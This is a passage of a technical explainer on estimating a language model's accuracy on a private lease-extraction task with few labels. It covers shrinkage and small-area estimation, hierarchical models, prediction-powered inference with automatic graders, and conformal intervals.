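The average prediction for a set of items can't differ from the true accuracy by more than the calibration error on that set. But ADeLe's error in predicting accuracy on one new task, such as leases, could be considerably larger than the 3.7 points in the table. That figure is an average over models and many held-out items, and predictions that are too high for one benchmark may cancel out ones that are too low for another.

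### How many leases could go unchecked

Even if the model gets only 75% of the leases right, the firm could use its answers without checking wherever the predictor gives them a high enough chance of being correct, and send the rest to a lawyer. The benchmark *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi et al., 2025) measures how well this can work. It scores a language model and a predictor as a pair, by how many items the predictor has to reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit.

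The share of leases the firm can leave unchecked depends heavily on the predictor's AUROC. If the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the firm accepts at most 5% errors among the unchecked leases, a rough calculation gives a share of 39% at an AUROC of 0.84, as on familiar tasks, and 12% at 0.75, as on new benchmarks. At o1's 0.71, which is still clearly better than chance, the share is about 4%, which saves the lawyer almost no work.

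The firm also has to know where to set the cutoff. If the predictions are 10 points too high, the model will succeed on only 85% of the leases where its predicted chance of success is 95%, and the unchecked group will contain far more errors than intended. The firm needs marked leases to correct this, and conformal prediction can use them to give a guarantee.

### Forecasts from a description alone

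Before the contract is signed, the firm may have no leases to rate, but it can still describe the task and how answers will be scored. The model must extract the termination clause from commercial leases, some of them amended, and an answer is right only if the party, date and notice period are all correct. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can forecast a score from such a description. They collected published results, mostly for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had a language model describe each test without giving its name or any results. To keep the forecasting models from relying on memorized results, they used 1,523 results from papers published in 2025.

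GPT-5's forecasts had a mean absolute error of 14.6 points. Guessing the average score every time gave an error of 23.0 points, and most of the other models tested did little better. In a smaller comparison on 140 descriptions, seven computer scientists had an error of 19.6 points and GPT-5 had 13.6. When GPT-5 reported high confidence, its error fell to 9.9 points. GPT-5 also forecast 79 results from papers too new for search engines to have indexed. With web search, its error was 14.0 points, so memory probably doesn't explain much of its success.

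Forecasts were about as accurate for newly created datasets (15.1 points) as for established ones (14.7), which is encouraging for a firm with a private task. But the target models already had many published results, and a firm usually wants a forecast for a new model with few or no evaluations. Park and colleagues leave that case to future work. A description also omits anything its writer doesn't know about, such as letters that change the notice period.

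Park and colleagues intend the method for early decisions, such as whether a pilot study is worthwhile. It can distinguish a task on which the model will score about 45% from one on which it will score about 80%, but they consider it too coarse to separate 73% from 74%. If the model's true accuracy on leases were 75%, an estimate from marking six random leases would be off by about 15 points on average, roughly the same as GPT-5's forecasts. Marking twelve would lower the average error to that of GPT-5's most confident forecasts.

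## Small-area estimation: combining a few local results with results on related tasks

The firm can take a weighted average of its own result on 40 leases and a prediction based on the model's results on other tasks. Survey statisticians worked out how to set the weights decades ago.

### Incomes in small places

After the 1970 census, the US Census Bureau had to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people. Its sample there was often too small to give a reliable average. The average for the surrounding county was steadier, but a village can be much richer or poorer than its county. In 1979, Fay and Herriot published a method that predicts each place's income with a regression and then combines the prediction with the place's own sample average, giving the sample average more weight where the sample is larger. On average, the combined figures had smaller errors than either the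 sample averages or the county averages. The Bureau used them for a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments.

Statisticians call this small-area estimation, although an "area" can be any small group, including one kind of task. The sample average is the direct estimate, and the regression gives the synthetic estimate. Shrinkage moves the direct estimate toward the synthetic one, and moves it further when the direct estimate is noisier.

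### How much weight the leases get

Suppose the firm also uses the model to extract other terms from contracts, such as rent reviews and repair duties, and has marked some of those results. A regression on these tasks predicts an accuracy of 86% for termination clauses. (The prediction could also come from elsewhere, such as the 79% from reweighting public category scores.)

Call the direct estimate Z and the synthetic estimate f. The direct estimate is unbiased and has a sampling variance of s². The synthetic estimate has no sampling noise to speak of, but tasks differ from their predictions, and A is the average squared distance between a task's true accuracy and its prediction. If the direct estimate gets weight w,

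combined estimate = w·Z + (1 − w)·f

The two errors have separate causes, one being the luck of the draw and the other the peculiarities of the task. If they are independent, the average squared error is

w²s² + (1 − w)²A

This is smallest where its slope is zero, so 2ws² = 2(1 − w)A, which gives

w = A / (A + s²)

With that weight, the average squared error is A·s² / (A + s²), which is smaller than both A and s².

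For the leases, s² is 0.75 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.0047. Suppose A is 0.0064, meaning that true accuracies typically lie about 8 points from their predictions. The direct estimate then gets a weight of 0.58, and the combined estimate is 0.58 × 75 + 0.42 × 86, or about 80%. Its standard error is 5.2 points instead of 6.8. The rough 95% range runs from 69% to 90%, compared with 61% to 89% from the leases alone. If the share of right answers stayed at 75%, a different number of marked leases would give these results:

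| Leases marked | Weight on direct estimate | Combined estimate | Standard error, combined | Standard error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 84% | 7.1 points | 15.3 points |
| 40 | 0.58 | 80% | 5.2 points | 6.8 points |
| 160 | 0.85 | 77% | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |

### Estimating A from the other tasks

The leases can't reveal A, because they are only one task. The firm has to estimate it from the others. On each of those, the direct result differs from the prediction partly because the task really is easier or harder than predicted and partly because of luck in the sample. The average squared gap is therefore about A + s², and subtracting the luck leaves

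A = average over tasks of (gap² − s²)

If the estimate of A is negative, statisticians set it to zero. The approach is called empirical Bayes because A, like a Bayesian prior, describes what to expect of a task before testing it, but is estimated from data.

Suppose the firm has six other tasks, each with an s² of 0.0040, and the results differ from the predictions by −16, +14, −10, +8, +2 and +2 points. The squared differences average 0.0104, and subtracting 0.0040 leaves 0.0064, the value used above.

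Six tasks are too few to estimate A reliably. Without the task with the 16-point gap, A would be 0.0034 and the estimate for the leases 81%. Without one of the tasks with a 2-point gap, A would be 0.0084 and the estimate 79%. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the standard error of A is about √(2/G) times the average squared gap, where G is the number of tasks. That is 0.0060 with six tasks, almost as large as A, and would be 0.0015 with 100. With six tasks, A also has about a one in nine chance of coming out as zero, in which case the formula would give the 40 leases no weight and return 86%.

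The regression also has to predict tasks it wasn't fitted to. If the firm fits it to all six tasks, the regression will match them too closely, and the estimate of A will be too small.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, estimated A for rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They got 0.0122 with a standard error of 0.0041, about a third of the estimate, even with 36 groups. The weights changed some cities' estimates much more than others. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above the level expected for its residents' ages, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage moved it to 3.5% above. Another city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points, and shrinkage moved it only to 19%.

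### A broad test on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran what seems to be the first broad test of this method on language models. They used 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday situations) and MedMCQA (medical exams), and three sets of questions with free-text answers. They divided each dataset into between 40 and more than 200 groups by topic or task, or by similarity of wording if it lacked those labels. The four models were small, such as Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B.

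The researchers drew a small sample of questions, estimated each model's accuracy on each group of questions, and compared each estimate with the model's accuracy on all the questions in that group. They repeated this 1,000 times. The synthetic estimate came from a program that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the wording of the questions, the model's confidence in its answers, and the names of the model and the task.

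On average, the combined estimate's mean squared error was 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the synthetic estimate's. Because these errors are squared, a 30% reduction makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. The synthetic estimate tended to be more accurate than the direct one in groups of up to 15 questions, but not always in larger groups, and the combined estimate stayed close to whichever was better. The combined estimate's 95% intervals were 20% narrower on average, and most had at least 90% coverage.

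In a second experiment, every group had the same number of questions. The table gives the median squared error across datasets, as a share of the direct estimate's error:

| Questions per group | Synthetic | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

These gains are much smaller than the formula implies. If the synthetic estimate has 0.90 times the direct estimate's squared error, combining them should bring the ratio down to 0.90 / 1.90 = 0.47, rather than the observed 0.81. The comparison is rough because it uses medians across datasets, but part of the shortfall is probably because the researchers had to estimate A and use a single value for all groups, whether the regression predicted them well or badly. At 40 leases, a ratio of about 0.85 would lower the firm's standard error from 6.8 points to 6.3, compared with 5.2 in the worked example.

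BIG-bench was an exception. Most of its groups were large, so the direct estimates were already precise and the synthetic ones did worse. On its free-text questions, the combined estimate had 1.6 times the squared error of the direct estimate. On SQuAD2.0, a later version of the reading test SQuAD, the combined estimate had less than half the error of the direct estimate, but the direct estimates were so poor that the groups probably had very few questions each.

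Fogliato and colleagues also tested the regression with different inputs removed. The estimates worsened most without the model's identity or its confidence, and changed little without the wording of the questions or the task. For a given model, the synthetic estimates were nearly the same for every topic, so the method mostly moved each topic's estimate toward the model's own average. A firm that applied it to leases would start from something close to an aggregate score and would learn little from the fact that the documents are leases.

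Further experiments with tabular data confirmed that the method needs many groups. On two datasets with fewer than ten groups, the synthetic estimate alone was more accurate than the combined one, possibly because there were too few groups to estimate the regression and A well.

### Hierarchical models

The calculation so far treats the firm's estimate of A as exact. A hierarchical Bayesian model instead gives A a range of plausible values and carries that uncertainty into the final interval. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The software is intended for evaluations that cost too much to repeat often, including ones with fewer than 20 results each.

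In the simplest version, the model's log-odds of success in each domain, such as coding, follow a bell curve around an overall mean. Its standard deviation, σ, plays the same role as √A. The software searches for combinations of domain accuracies, overall mean and σ that fit the results. Larger versions add levels, so a low score on one reasoning test also lowers the estimate for another.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the hierarchical model on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, close to the raw scores, because samples that large are shrunk very little. Pooling all the questions would give an overall accuracy of 78%, since most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model puts overall accuracy midway between the two domain estimates. The example shows how to use the software,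 but it doesn't test whether the estimates for small tasks are more accurate. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, lists estimating the correlations between related tasks as a possible extension.

When there are few results, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. In this demonstration, the researchers assumed that σ was probably around 0.1 or less. At an accuracy of 80%, a σ of 0.1 equals only 1.6 percentage points. Forty answers are too few to outweigh such an assumption, though thousands can. If σ stayed at 0.1, the firm's leases would get a weight of about 5%.

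Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use a version that is easier to picture, treating the prediction as a number of imaginary items the model has already answered. For the leases, a prediction of 86% with an A of 0.0064 counts as 17.8 imaginary leases, of which the model got 15.3 right. Adding the 40 real leases, of which it got 30 right, gives 45.3 out of 57.8, or 78%. This is slightly below the earlier 80% because the two methods calculate the sampling variance differently.

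Imaginary items also solve a problem with perfect scores. If the model had got all 40 leases right, the usual formula would give a sampling variance of zero, so the direct estimate would get all the weight and the firm would report 100%. Adding the imaginary leases to the count gives an estimate of 96%.

In an example by Longjohn and colleagues, model B is truly better than model A on one task with 200 questions and equal to it on two much larger tasks. Resampling the results doesn't establish that B is better overall, but a hierarchical model with about 4,000 imaginary items per task does. However, the imaginary items give model B an accuracy of 52.5%, exactly its true accuracy on the small task, and a firm that already knew this accuracy so well wouldn't need to test.

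The weights also depend on s², which is too small if the items resemble each other. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups questions with similar wording and assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every question in a group. In tests on four sets of security attacks against two models with 2.8 billion parameters, this method reduced the mean absolute error by 4 to 73%. The usual approach overstated the number of independent items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the firm's 40 leases were worth only 20 independent ones, their weight would fall from 0.58 to 0.41.

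Llewellyn and colleagues calculate an overall score by counting every group of questions equally, whatever its size. That is reasonable when a benchmark happens to contain many near-copies of one attack. But if most of the firm's work comes from one landlord's template, that template should count for most of the estimate.

### When the local task is the unusual one

The main objection to shrinkage is that it lowers the average error over many tasks, but the firm has only one. Suppose the model's true accuracy on the leases is 60%. Then 30 out of 40 was a lucky result, since the model had less than a 4% chance of doing that well, and shrinkage moved the estimate further from the truth, from 75% to 80%.

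A more typical result would be 24 out of 40. The direct estimate of 60% would get a weight of 0.52, and the combined estimate would be 73%, which is 13 points too high. The formula would give a standard error of 5.6 points and a 95% range from 61% to 84%, which narrowly excludes the true accuracy. If the firm repeated this with new samples of 40 leases, the range would include the true accuracy only about 31% of the time.

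For a task at a given distance from its prediction, shrinkage reduces the average squared error if

distance² < 2A + s²

In the worked example, the limit is 13 points, so the combined estimate is better on average if the true accuracy is above 73%. If true accuracies are normally distributed around their predictions, about 90% of tasks are within the limit. For the other 10%, the direct estimate is better on average.

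A well-known example from baseball shows the same pattern. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking every player's average toward the group's reduced the total squared error by 71% and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18. Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He started at 40.0% and hit 34.6% over the rest of the season, so the shrunken prediction of 29.0% was slightly further off than his raw average. His earlier seasons had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter, but the method didn't use them.

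The objection therefore depends on whether the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the firm has no reason to expect the leases to differ from their prediction more than the other tasks do. The firm does have a reason if it knows that only the lease files contain letters changing the notice period. Fogliato and colleagues accept the broader point that someone interested in only some of the groups shouldn't try to minimise the average error over all of them.

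How much harm shrinkage does also depends on how the unusual group came to attention. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation in subgroups* (2026) simulated drug trials in which the drug failed in one group of patients. Applying the result for all patients to that group was badly misleading, with a coverage of 15%. A simple form of shrinkage had a coverage of 93%, and its typical error was only slightly larger than that of the group's own data (0.22 against 0.20 on a logarithmic scale).

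When the analyst instead picked the group with the worst result, shrinkage was clearly more accurate, with an error of 0.27 against 0.40. The worst result is usually due partly to bad luck, and shrinkage corrects for some of that. A firm that singles out leases because they scored lowest among twenty tasks should therefore shrink its estimate for them. The earlier case applies if the firm only ever wanted to process leases.

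### Ways to limit the damage

One reply is to use wider intervals. Fogliato and colleagues used intervals that remain valid even when the gaps between tasks' true accuracies and their predictions don't follow a bell curve, for example because a few tasks are very unusual. But the stated coverage is guaranteed only on average across tasks. If 95 of 100 intervals contain their task's true accuracy, the interval for the lease task could still be among the five that don't. A direct interval is designed to have its stated coverage for the lease task itself, so the firm should report it next to the combined estimate.

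Another is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. In the baseball example, Efron and Morris capped the move at about two thirds of a standard error, which gave 35.1% for Clemente, close to the actual 34.6%. The cap kept 80% of the expected benefit of shrinkage and reduced the worst expected squared error for any one player from 4.6 times that of the direct estimate to 1.5 times. If the lease firm allowed a move of at most one standard error, a result of 30 out of 40 would still give an estimate of 80%, but 24 out of 40 would give 68% instead of 73%.

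Adaptive borrowing uses the data to determine which kinds of information to share. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) developed it in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* for school tests, where some groups of pupils are too small for a published average. A standard model lets the general level vary between places but assumes that a pupil's background has the same effect everywhere. Their model estimates separately how much each effect varies and borrows less for those that vary more. For an AI model's accuracy on leases, extra pages might do about the same harm for every client, while amendments might do far more harm for some clients than for others. The method would then borrow much more across clients to estimate the effect of length than to estimate the effect of amendments.

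In a simulation of US mathematics tests, the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time when the states were similar and 50% of the time when they weren't. The adaptive model's intervals contained it 93% of the time in both cases, but its estimates were less accurate overall, mainly because of groups with ten or fewer pupils. When the states were dissimilar and groups had more than 30 pupils, the adaptive model's average error was 5.2 points on a 500-point scale, compared with 6.4 for the standard model. Even so, Yavuz and Kaplan found no gain in precision over the direct estimates in this simulation.

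In real results from 78 countries in the international PISA tests, the adaptive intervals for groups of up to 30 pupils were 28% narrower than the direct ones and overlapped with them 97% of the time. The standard model's intervals were only about 6 points wide and overlapped with the direct ones 34% of the time. The true averages are unknown, so the narrower intervals aren't necessarily more accurate. An ordinary hierarchical model did almost as well when it also let every effect vary by country, so the flexibility mattered more than the adaptive method. Data from 78 countries are enough to estimate how much each effect varies, but a firm with six tasks would depend largely on its starting assumptions.

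The simplest safeguard is to check the residual, the gap between the direct and synthetic estimates. For an ordinary task, its standard deviation is √(A + s²), or 10.5 points in the worked example, so the firm's gap of 11 points is unremarkable. If the model had instead got 24 out of 40 right, the gap would be 26 points, or 2.3 standard deviations. A gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time if leases were an ordinary task, so the firm should then stop using the prediction and report 60%. NIST notes that mixed models, which include hierarchical ones, have a similar advantage, because evaluators can check some of their assumptions and a failed check may reveal a flaw in the benchmark's design.

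With 40 leases, however, the check misses many unusual tasks. If the firm drops the prediction whenever the gap exceeds two standard deviations, it will do so about 68% of the time when the model's true accuracy is 60%, but only 19% of the time when it is 70%, even though shrinkage still does more harm than good at 70%. The firm should therefore also read the ten leases the model got wrong. If most contain letters changing the notice period, and none of the other tasks involves such letters, the firm has good reason to drop the prediction even if the gap is within two standard deviations.

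## Combining a few checked answers with many automatic gradings

Shrinkage uses results from other tasks, but the firm also has thousands of its own leases that nobody has marked. A second language model could grade the first one's answers on all of them for much less than a lawyer would charge. Grading more leases wouldn't reduce the grader's bias, but the firm can measure that bias by comparing the grader's marks with a lawyer's on a random sample, and then subtract it.

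Suppose the firm can pay a lawyer to mark the model's answers on 100 leases instead of 40. It draws 1,000 leases at random from its files and has the grader pass or fail the model's answer on each. The lawyer then marks a random 100 of those answers without seeing the grades.

### Subtracting the grader's bias

The true accuracy equals the average grade minus the grader's bias, which is the average grade minus the true accuracy. The firm can calculate the average grade from all 1,000 leases, but it can estimate the bias only from the 100 that the lawyer has marked:

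estimate = average grade on all leases − (average grade − share right) on the checked leases

Suppose the grader passes 840 of the 1,000 answers, and the 100 checked leases come out like this:

| | Lawyer: right | Lawyer: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Grader: fail | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The grader passed 80% of these answers and the lawyer accepted 75%, so the estimated bias is 5 points. The estimate for all the leases is 84 − 5 = 79%.

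This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues. The paper credits an equivalent method to Chaganty and colleagues, who used it in 2018 to correct older automatic measures of text quality. Prediction-powered inference makes the same correction as AIPW, but uses a grader's verdicts instead of predictions from older models' results. It needs the lawyer's answers only for the checked leases, whereas AIPW would have needed them for every lease in the pool.

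As with AIPW, the result is unbiased even if the automatic grades are poor. Over many random samples, the grader's average grade on all the leases and its average on the checked leases cancel, which leaves the share of checked answers that were right. For example, a grader that passes everything gives 100 − (100 − 75) = 75%, the same as the direct estimate. But the result is unbiased only if the lawyer chooses at random which leases to check. If the lawyer checked only answers that the grader had failed, the estimated bias would be wrong for the other answers.

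### Setting the size of the correction

A poor grader can still make the estimate noisier. One that flips a coin for each lease will pass a few more or fewer of the 100 checked leases than of all 1,000, and the formula treats this accident as information. A tuned version multiplies the correction by a coefficient c:

estimate = share right on the checked leases + c × (average grade on all leases − average grade on the checked leases)

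Setting c = 1 gives the formula above, and setting c = 0 gives the direct estimate. The variance is smallest when c equals the covariance of grades and marks divided by the variance of the grades. For pass-or-fail grades, this is the share of passed answers that are right minus the share of failed answers that are right. In the example, c is 72/80 − 3/20 = 0.75, so the estimate is 75 + 0.75 × (84 − 80) = 78%. For the coin-flipping grader, the best c is zero.

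| | Standard error, c = 1 | Standard error, best c |
|---|---|---|
| Grader in the example | 3.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Coin flips | 6.4 points | 4.3 points |

The direct estimate from 100 leases also has a standard error of 4.3 points. Tuning therefore makes little difference with a good grader but prevents a bad one from making the estimate worse. The firm has to estimate c from the same 100 marks, which adds a little error. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using only the marks and pass-or-fail grades of randomly chosen items has a smaller variance than the tuned one.

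### What each label is worth

Call the variance of a single mark v, the number of checked leases n and the number of graded leases M. The grades explain a share R² of the variance, which for a single grader is the squared correlation between grades and marks. The tuned method averages the explained part over all M leases and the unexplained part over only the n checked ones, so the variance of the estimate is

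R²v / M + (1 − R²)v / n

The direct estimate has a variance of v/n. Dividing this by the expression above, and writing π for the share of leases checked (n/M), gives

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

If the firm checks a tenth of the leases and the grades explain half the variance, the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8, so the lawyer's 100 marks are as informative as 180 would be without the grader. (In the example R² is 0.48, which also gives about 1.8.) Grading a million leases instead of 1,000 would raise the gain only to 2, because the lawyer's 100 marks still limit how precisely the firm knows the bias.

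A high rate of agreement with the lawyer doesn't guarantee a high R². If a model is right 95% of the time, a grader that passes everything agrees with the lawyer on 95% of the leases but explains none of the variance. Even a grader that does look for mistakes is less useful when mistakes are rare. The table shows the gain from one that judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, if the firm has unlimited gradings:

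| Model's true accuracy | R² | Each label counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

At 95% accuracy, about two thirds of the answers the grader marks wrong are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that corrected automatic grading improves most on human marking alone when accuracy is near 50%. A firm that needs 95% of its clauses right would therefore save less of the lawyer's time than one checking a mediocre model.

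### The limit of about two

The main result of Dorner and colleagues limits how much a grader can help when it is no better than the model it grades. If the grader disagrees with the expert at least as often as the model is wrong, but no more than half the time, R² can't exceed 0.5. Adding its grades then helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels, however many answers it marks.

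The proof also gives a more precise limit. Let b be the model's accuracy, assumed to be at least 50%. The variance of a mark is then b(1 − b). If the grader disagrees with the expert as often as the model is wrong, at least (1 − b)/2 of this variance remains unexplained. This is 1/(2b) of the total variance, so each label counts as at most 2b labels. The limit is 1.5 for a model with 75% accuracy and approaches 2 only as accuracy approaches 100%. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles. In the lease example the grader was wrong 11 times and the model 25 times, so the limit is above two, but the actual gain is still below two.

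Automatic grading is especially unreliable when the model is better than the grader. Suppose the grader extracts each termination clause itself and passes the model's answer if the two match. It will then fail a correct answer that takes account of a letter it missed. Dorner and colleagues prove that if each item has only two possible answers, and several models are right on every item the grader gets right, such grades rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy. In a less extreme test, they used Llama-3 70B, which had 79% accuracy on MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that benchmark, and the ranking changed considerably. A simulated grader with only 60% accuracy but random mistakes kept the ranking almost intact, so systematic mistakes can distort a ranking more than frequent random ones.

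In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where people compare chatbots' answers, the best possible gain was usually below 2, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. With pass-or-fail grades, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Replacing those grades with the grader's probability for each answer raised the gain, but the gain stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues report that in earlier studies the gain rarely exceeded 1.5 and never reached 2.

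The limit applies to any cheap grader, including a paralegal who makes as many mistakes as the model. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Checking a clause may be easier than finding it if the model quotes the page it relied on, but a grader that looks only at that page will miss an amendment elsewhere in the file.

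### LACE

Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains from a method they published in August 2026, called LACE (Local Augmented Control-Variate Evaluation). This is the group whose deployment-weighted scores were discussed under reweighting, not the one that compared 11 prediction methods. A control variate is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the quantity of interest and whose average is known more precisely, such as the automatic grade in the tuned formula.

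LACE changes that formula in two ways. It estimates accuracy separately for each topic or level of difficulty, and it uses several automatic signals, each with its own coefficient. The coefficients can differ between levels, so a signal can count for a lot on easy items and little on hard ones. In the experiments there were six signals:

- the average of a grader's scores under three differently worded prompts
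- how much those three scores disagreed
- the evaluated model's stated confidence
- three comparisons of its answer with those of other models, one for each

The researchers tested LACE on 500 items from each of eight benchmarks, including MATH-500, MMLU and GSM8K. The models were Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B, and the grader was Claude Opus 4.6. They revealed the correct marks for 50, 100 or 200 items, estimated how accuracy varied with difficulty or question length, and compared the result with the one from all 500 marks. The gain is the average squared error from using the revealed marks alone, divided by the method's own error. For LACE it ranged from 2.73 to 11.03 across the combinations of benchmark, model and number of marks. The averages were:

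| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| LACE | 5.53 |
| Predicted marks from all six signals, with no correction | 2.65 |
| LACE with the same coefficients at every level | 1.57 |
| Stratified prediction-powered inference, adapted | 0.79 |
| Local prediction-powered inference | 0.62 |

A gain below 1 means the method did worse than one that ignores the signals. The two weakest methods were at a disadvantage. Other researchers designed the stratified method to estimate overall accuracy, not a curve, and spreading 50 marks over five groups leaves few in each. The local method uses the grader's raw score with a coefficient fixed at 1, so nothing limits the harm from a noisy score.

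LACE's results were much less consistent when it estimated each level without using items from neighbouring levels. On the three benchmarks with natural levels, such as school grades, the gains ranged from 0.34 to 7.27. With 50 marks, five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model had a gain below 1, probably because a handful of marks per level is too few to fit six coefficients. A firm that wanted a separate figure for amended leases on poor scans could have the same problem.

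Zhang and colleagues derived two extensions but didn't test them on benchmark data. One estimates the difference between two models directly. The other, the deployment-weighted score, applies the same correction after reweighting the items to match the deployer's mix. The theory makes the usual reweighting assumption that each kind of item behaves the same in the evaluation and in deployment, and also assumes that the deployer knows the weights. The lease firm doesn't need this score if its 1,000 leases are a random draw from its own work, but it might if a new client brought a different mix.

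### Whether the two results conflict

LACE's gains can exceed the limit of two because its main experiments don't meet the conditions for that limit. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, is much stronger than the three models it graded. If the formula applied exactly, a gain of 5.53 would mean that the signals explained about 82% of the variance. That is possible only if the signals together are wrong at most about a third as often as the model being graded. Zhang and colleagues didn't report R² for the real benchmarks, so this can't be checked directly.

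The extra signals also matter. Without the three comparisons with other models, LACE kept only 42 to 52% of its efficiency, a gain of roughly 2.3 to 2.8. This may help explain the results with weaker graders, which are harder to reconcile with the limit. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B replaced Opus both as grader and as the strongest comparison model, the average gain was still 3.82. Several imperfect signals can be more accurate together than any of them alone, so the limit may not apply to the combination even though it would apply to the grader alone. It is more surprising that the gain rose from 1.57 to 5.53 just from letting the coefficients vary with difficulty or length. For that to happen, each signal's usefulness would have to change a great deal between, say, short and long questions.

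The studies also measure gains against different targets. Dorner and colleagues consider generalized accuracy (on all similar items), which is what the firm wants, while LACE's benchmark experiments consider accuracy on 500 particular items. For generalized accuracy, the gain can't exceed 1/π, even with perfect signals, because the graded leases are themselves only a sample. With 200 marks for 500 items, that maximum is 2.5, but LACE's average gain for its 500 particular items was 5.43. If LACE's signals explained 82% of the variance on the firm's leases, checking 100 of 1,000 would give a gain of about 3.8. In simulations with artificial data, where the researchers drew new items each time and measured error against the whole population's true accuracy, the average gain was 2.13.

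How much a firm can save therefore depends largely on which model it uses. If it runs a cheap model on thousands of leases and has a much stronger one grade a sample, a gain above two is plausible. If it already uses the strongest model available, it should expect a gain below two unless checking is easier than extracting. Automatic grading costs little. In the LACE experiments, nine calls to Opus cost about 4 cents per item, and nine calls to the open model GPT-OSS-20B cost about 0.05 cents. Leases are much longer than benchmark questions, so grading them would cost more, but probably still far less than a lawyer's time.

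### Correcting each group separately

A grader may be lenient on poor scans and strict on typed amendments. Stratified prediction-powered inference estimates the grader's bias separately in each group, then weights the results by each group's share of the work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates how often the grader passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones, and can let these rates differ between groups.

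A grader that is weaker than the model overall could be stronger in some groups, and the gain there could exceed the limit of two. Dorner and colleagues looked for this in the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the gain was below two in every subject. Even when Claude, the stronger model, graded GPT-4, the gain was above two in only 6 subjects.

Splitting a small number of marked items between many groups can also make the estimate less accurate. Zhang and colleagues divided items into 10 or 25 groups, by difficulty or length, by the grader's score, or by both, and marked the same share of each group. Compared with choosing items at random, this typically raised LACE's squared error by 53 to 67% with 50 marked items and by 22 to 29% with 100. With 200, it lowered the error by 9 to 23%. With 100 marked items, the firm would probably do better to compare two or three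 broad groups, such as leases with and without amendments, than to use finer ones.

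## Conformal prediction: intervals with a guaranteed hit rate

A prediction such as 79% from reweighting or 86% from a regression is of limited use without a margin of error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the margin from the size of past errors. It works with any prediction method and doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, but it assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the cases were equally likely to come in any order.

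### The method and its proof

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fix the prediction method, using separate data.
2. Apply it to n past cases with known outcomes and record the size of each error.
3. Choose a miss rate α (10% for a 90% interval) and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Find the k-th smallest error and put that margin on both sides of the new prediction.

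This works because, if the cases are exchangeable, the new case's unknown error is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions when it is sorted together with the n old ones. The interval contains the true outcome if the new error is no larger than the k-th smallest old one, which holds whenever it is among the k smallest of all n + 1. The chance of that is k / (n + 1), and since k was rounded up, this is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof and adds that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two errors are equal. Step 1 uses separate data because a method fitted to the old cases would make smaller errors on them than on a new one.

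The list of old errors has only n entries, so k can't be larger than n. This means n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, the margin is infinite, and an interval for accuracy runs from 0% to 100%.

### An interval for a new task

To get an interval for accuracy on the leases, the firm needs past tasks as its cases. In the small-area example it had six, and their results missed the regression's predictions by 16, 14, 10, 8, 2 and 2 points. Suppose the firm fitted the regression to other tasks, so that these six are a fair test. They are still too few for a 90% interval, because the most that six cases can guarantee is 6/7, or 86%. If the firm adds three more tasks with errors of 11, 7 and 5 points, the sorted list is

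2, 2, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 14, 16

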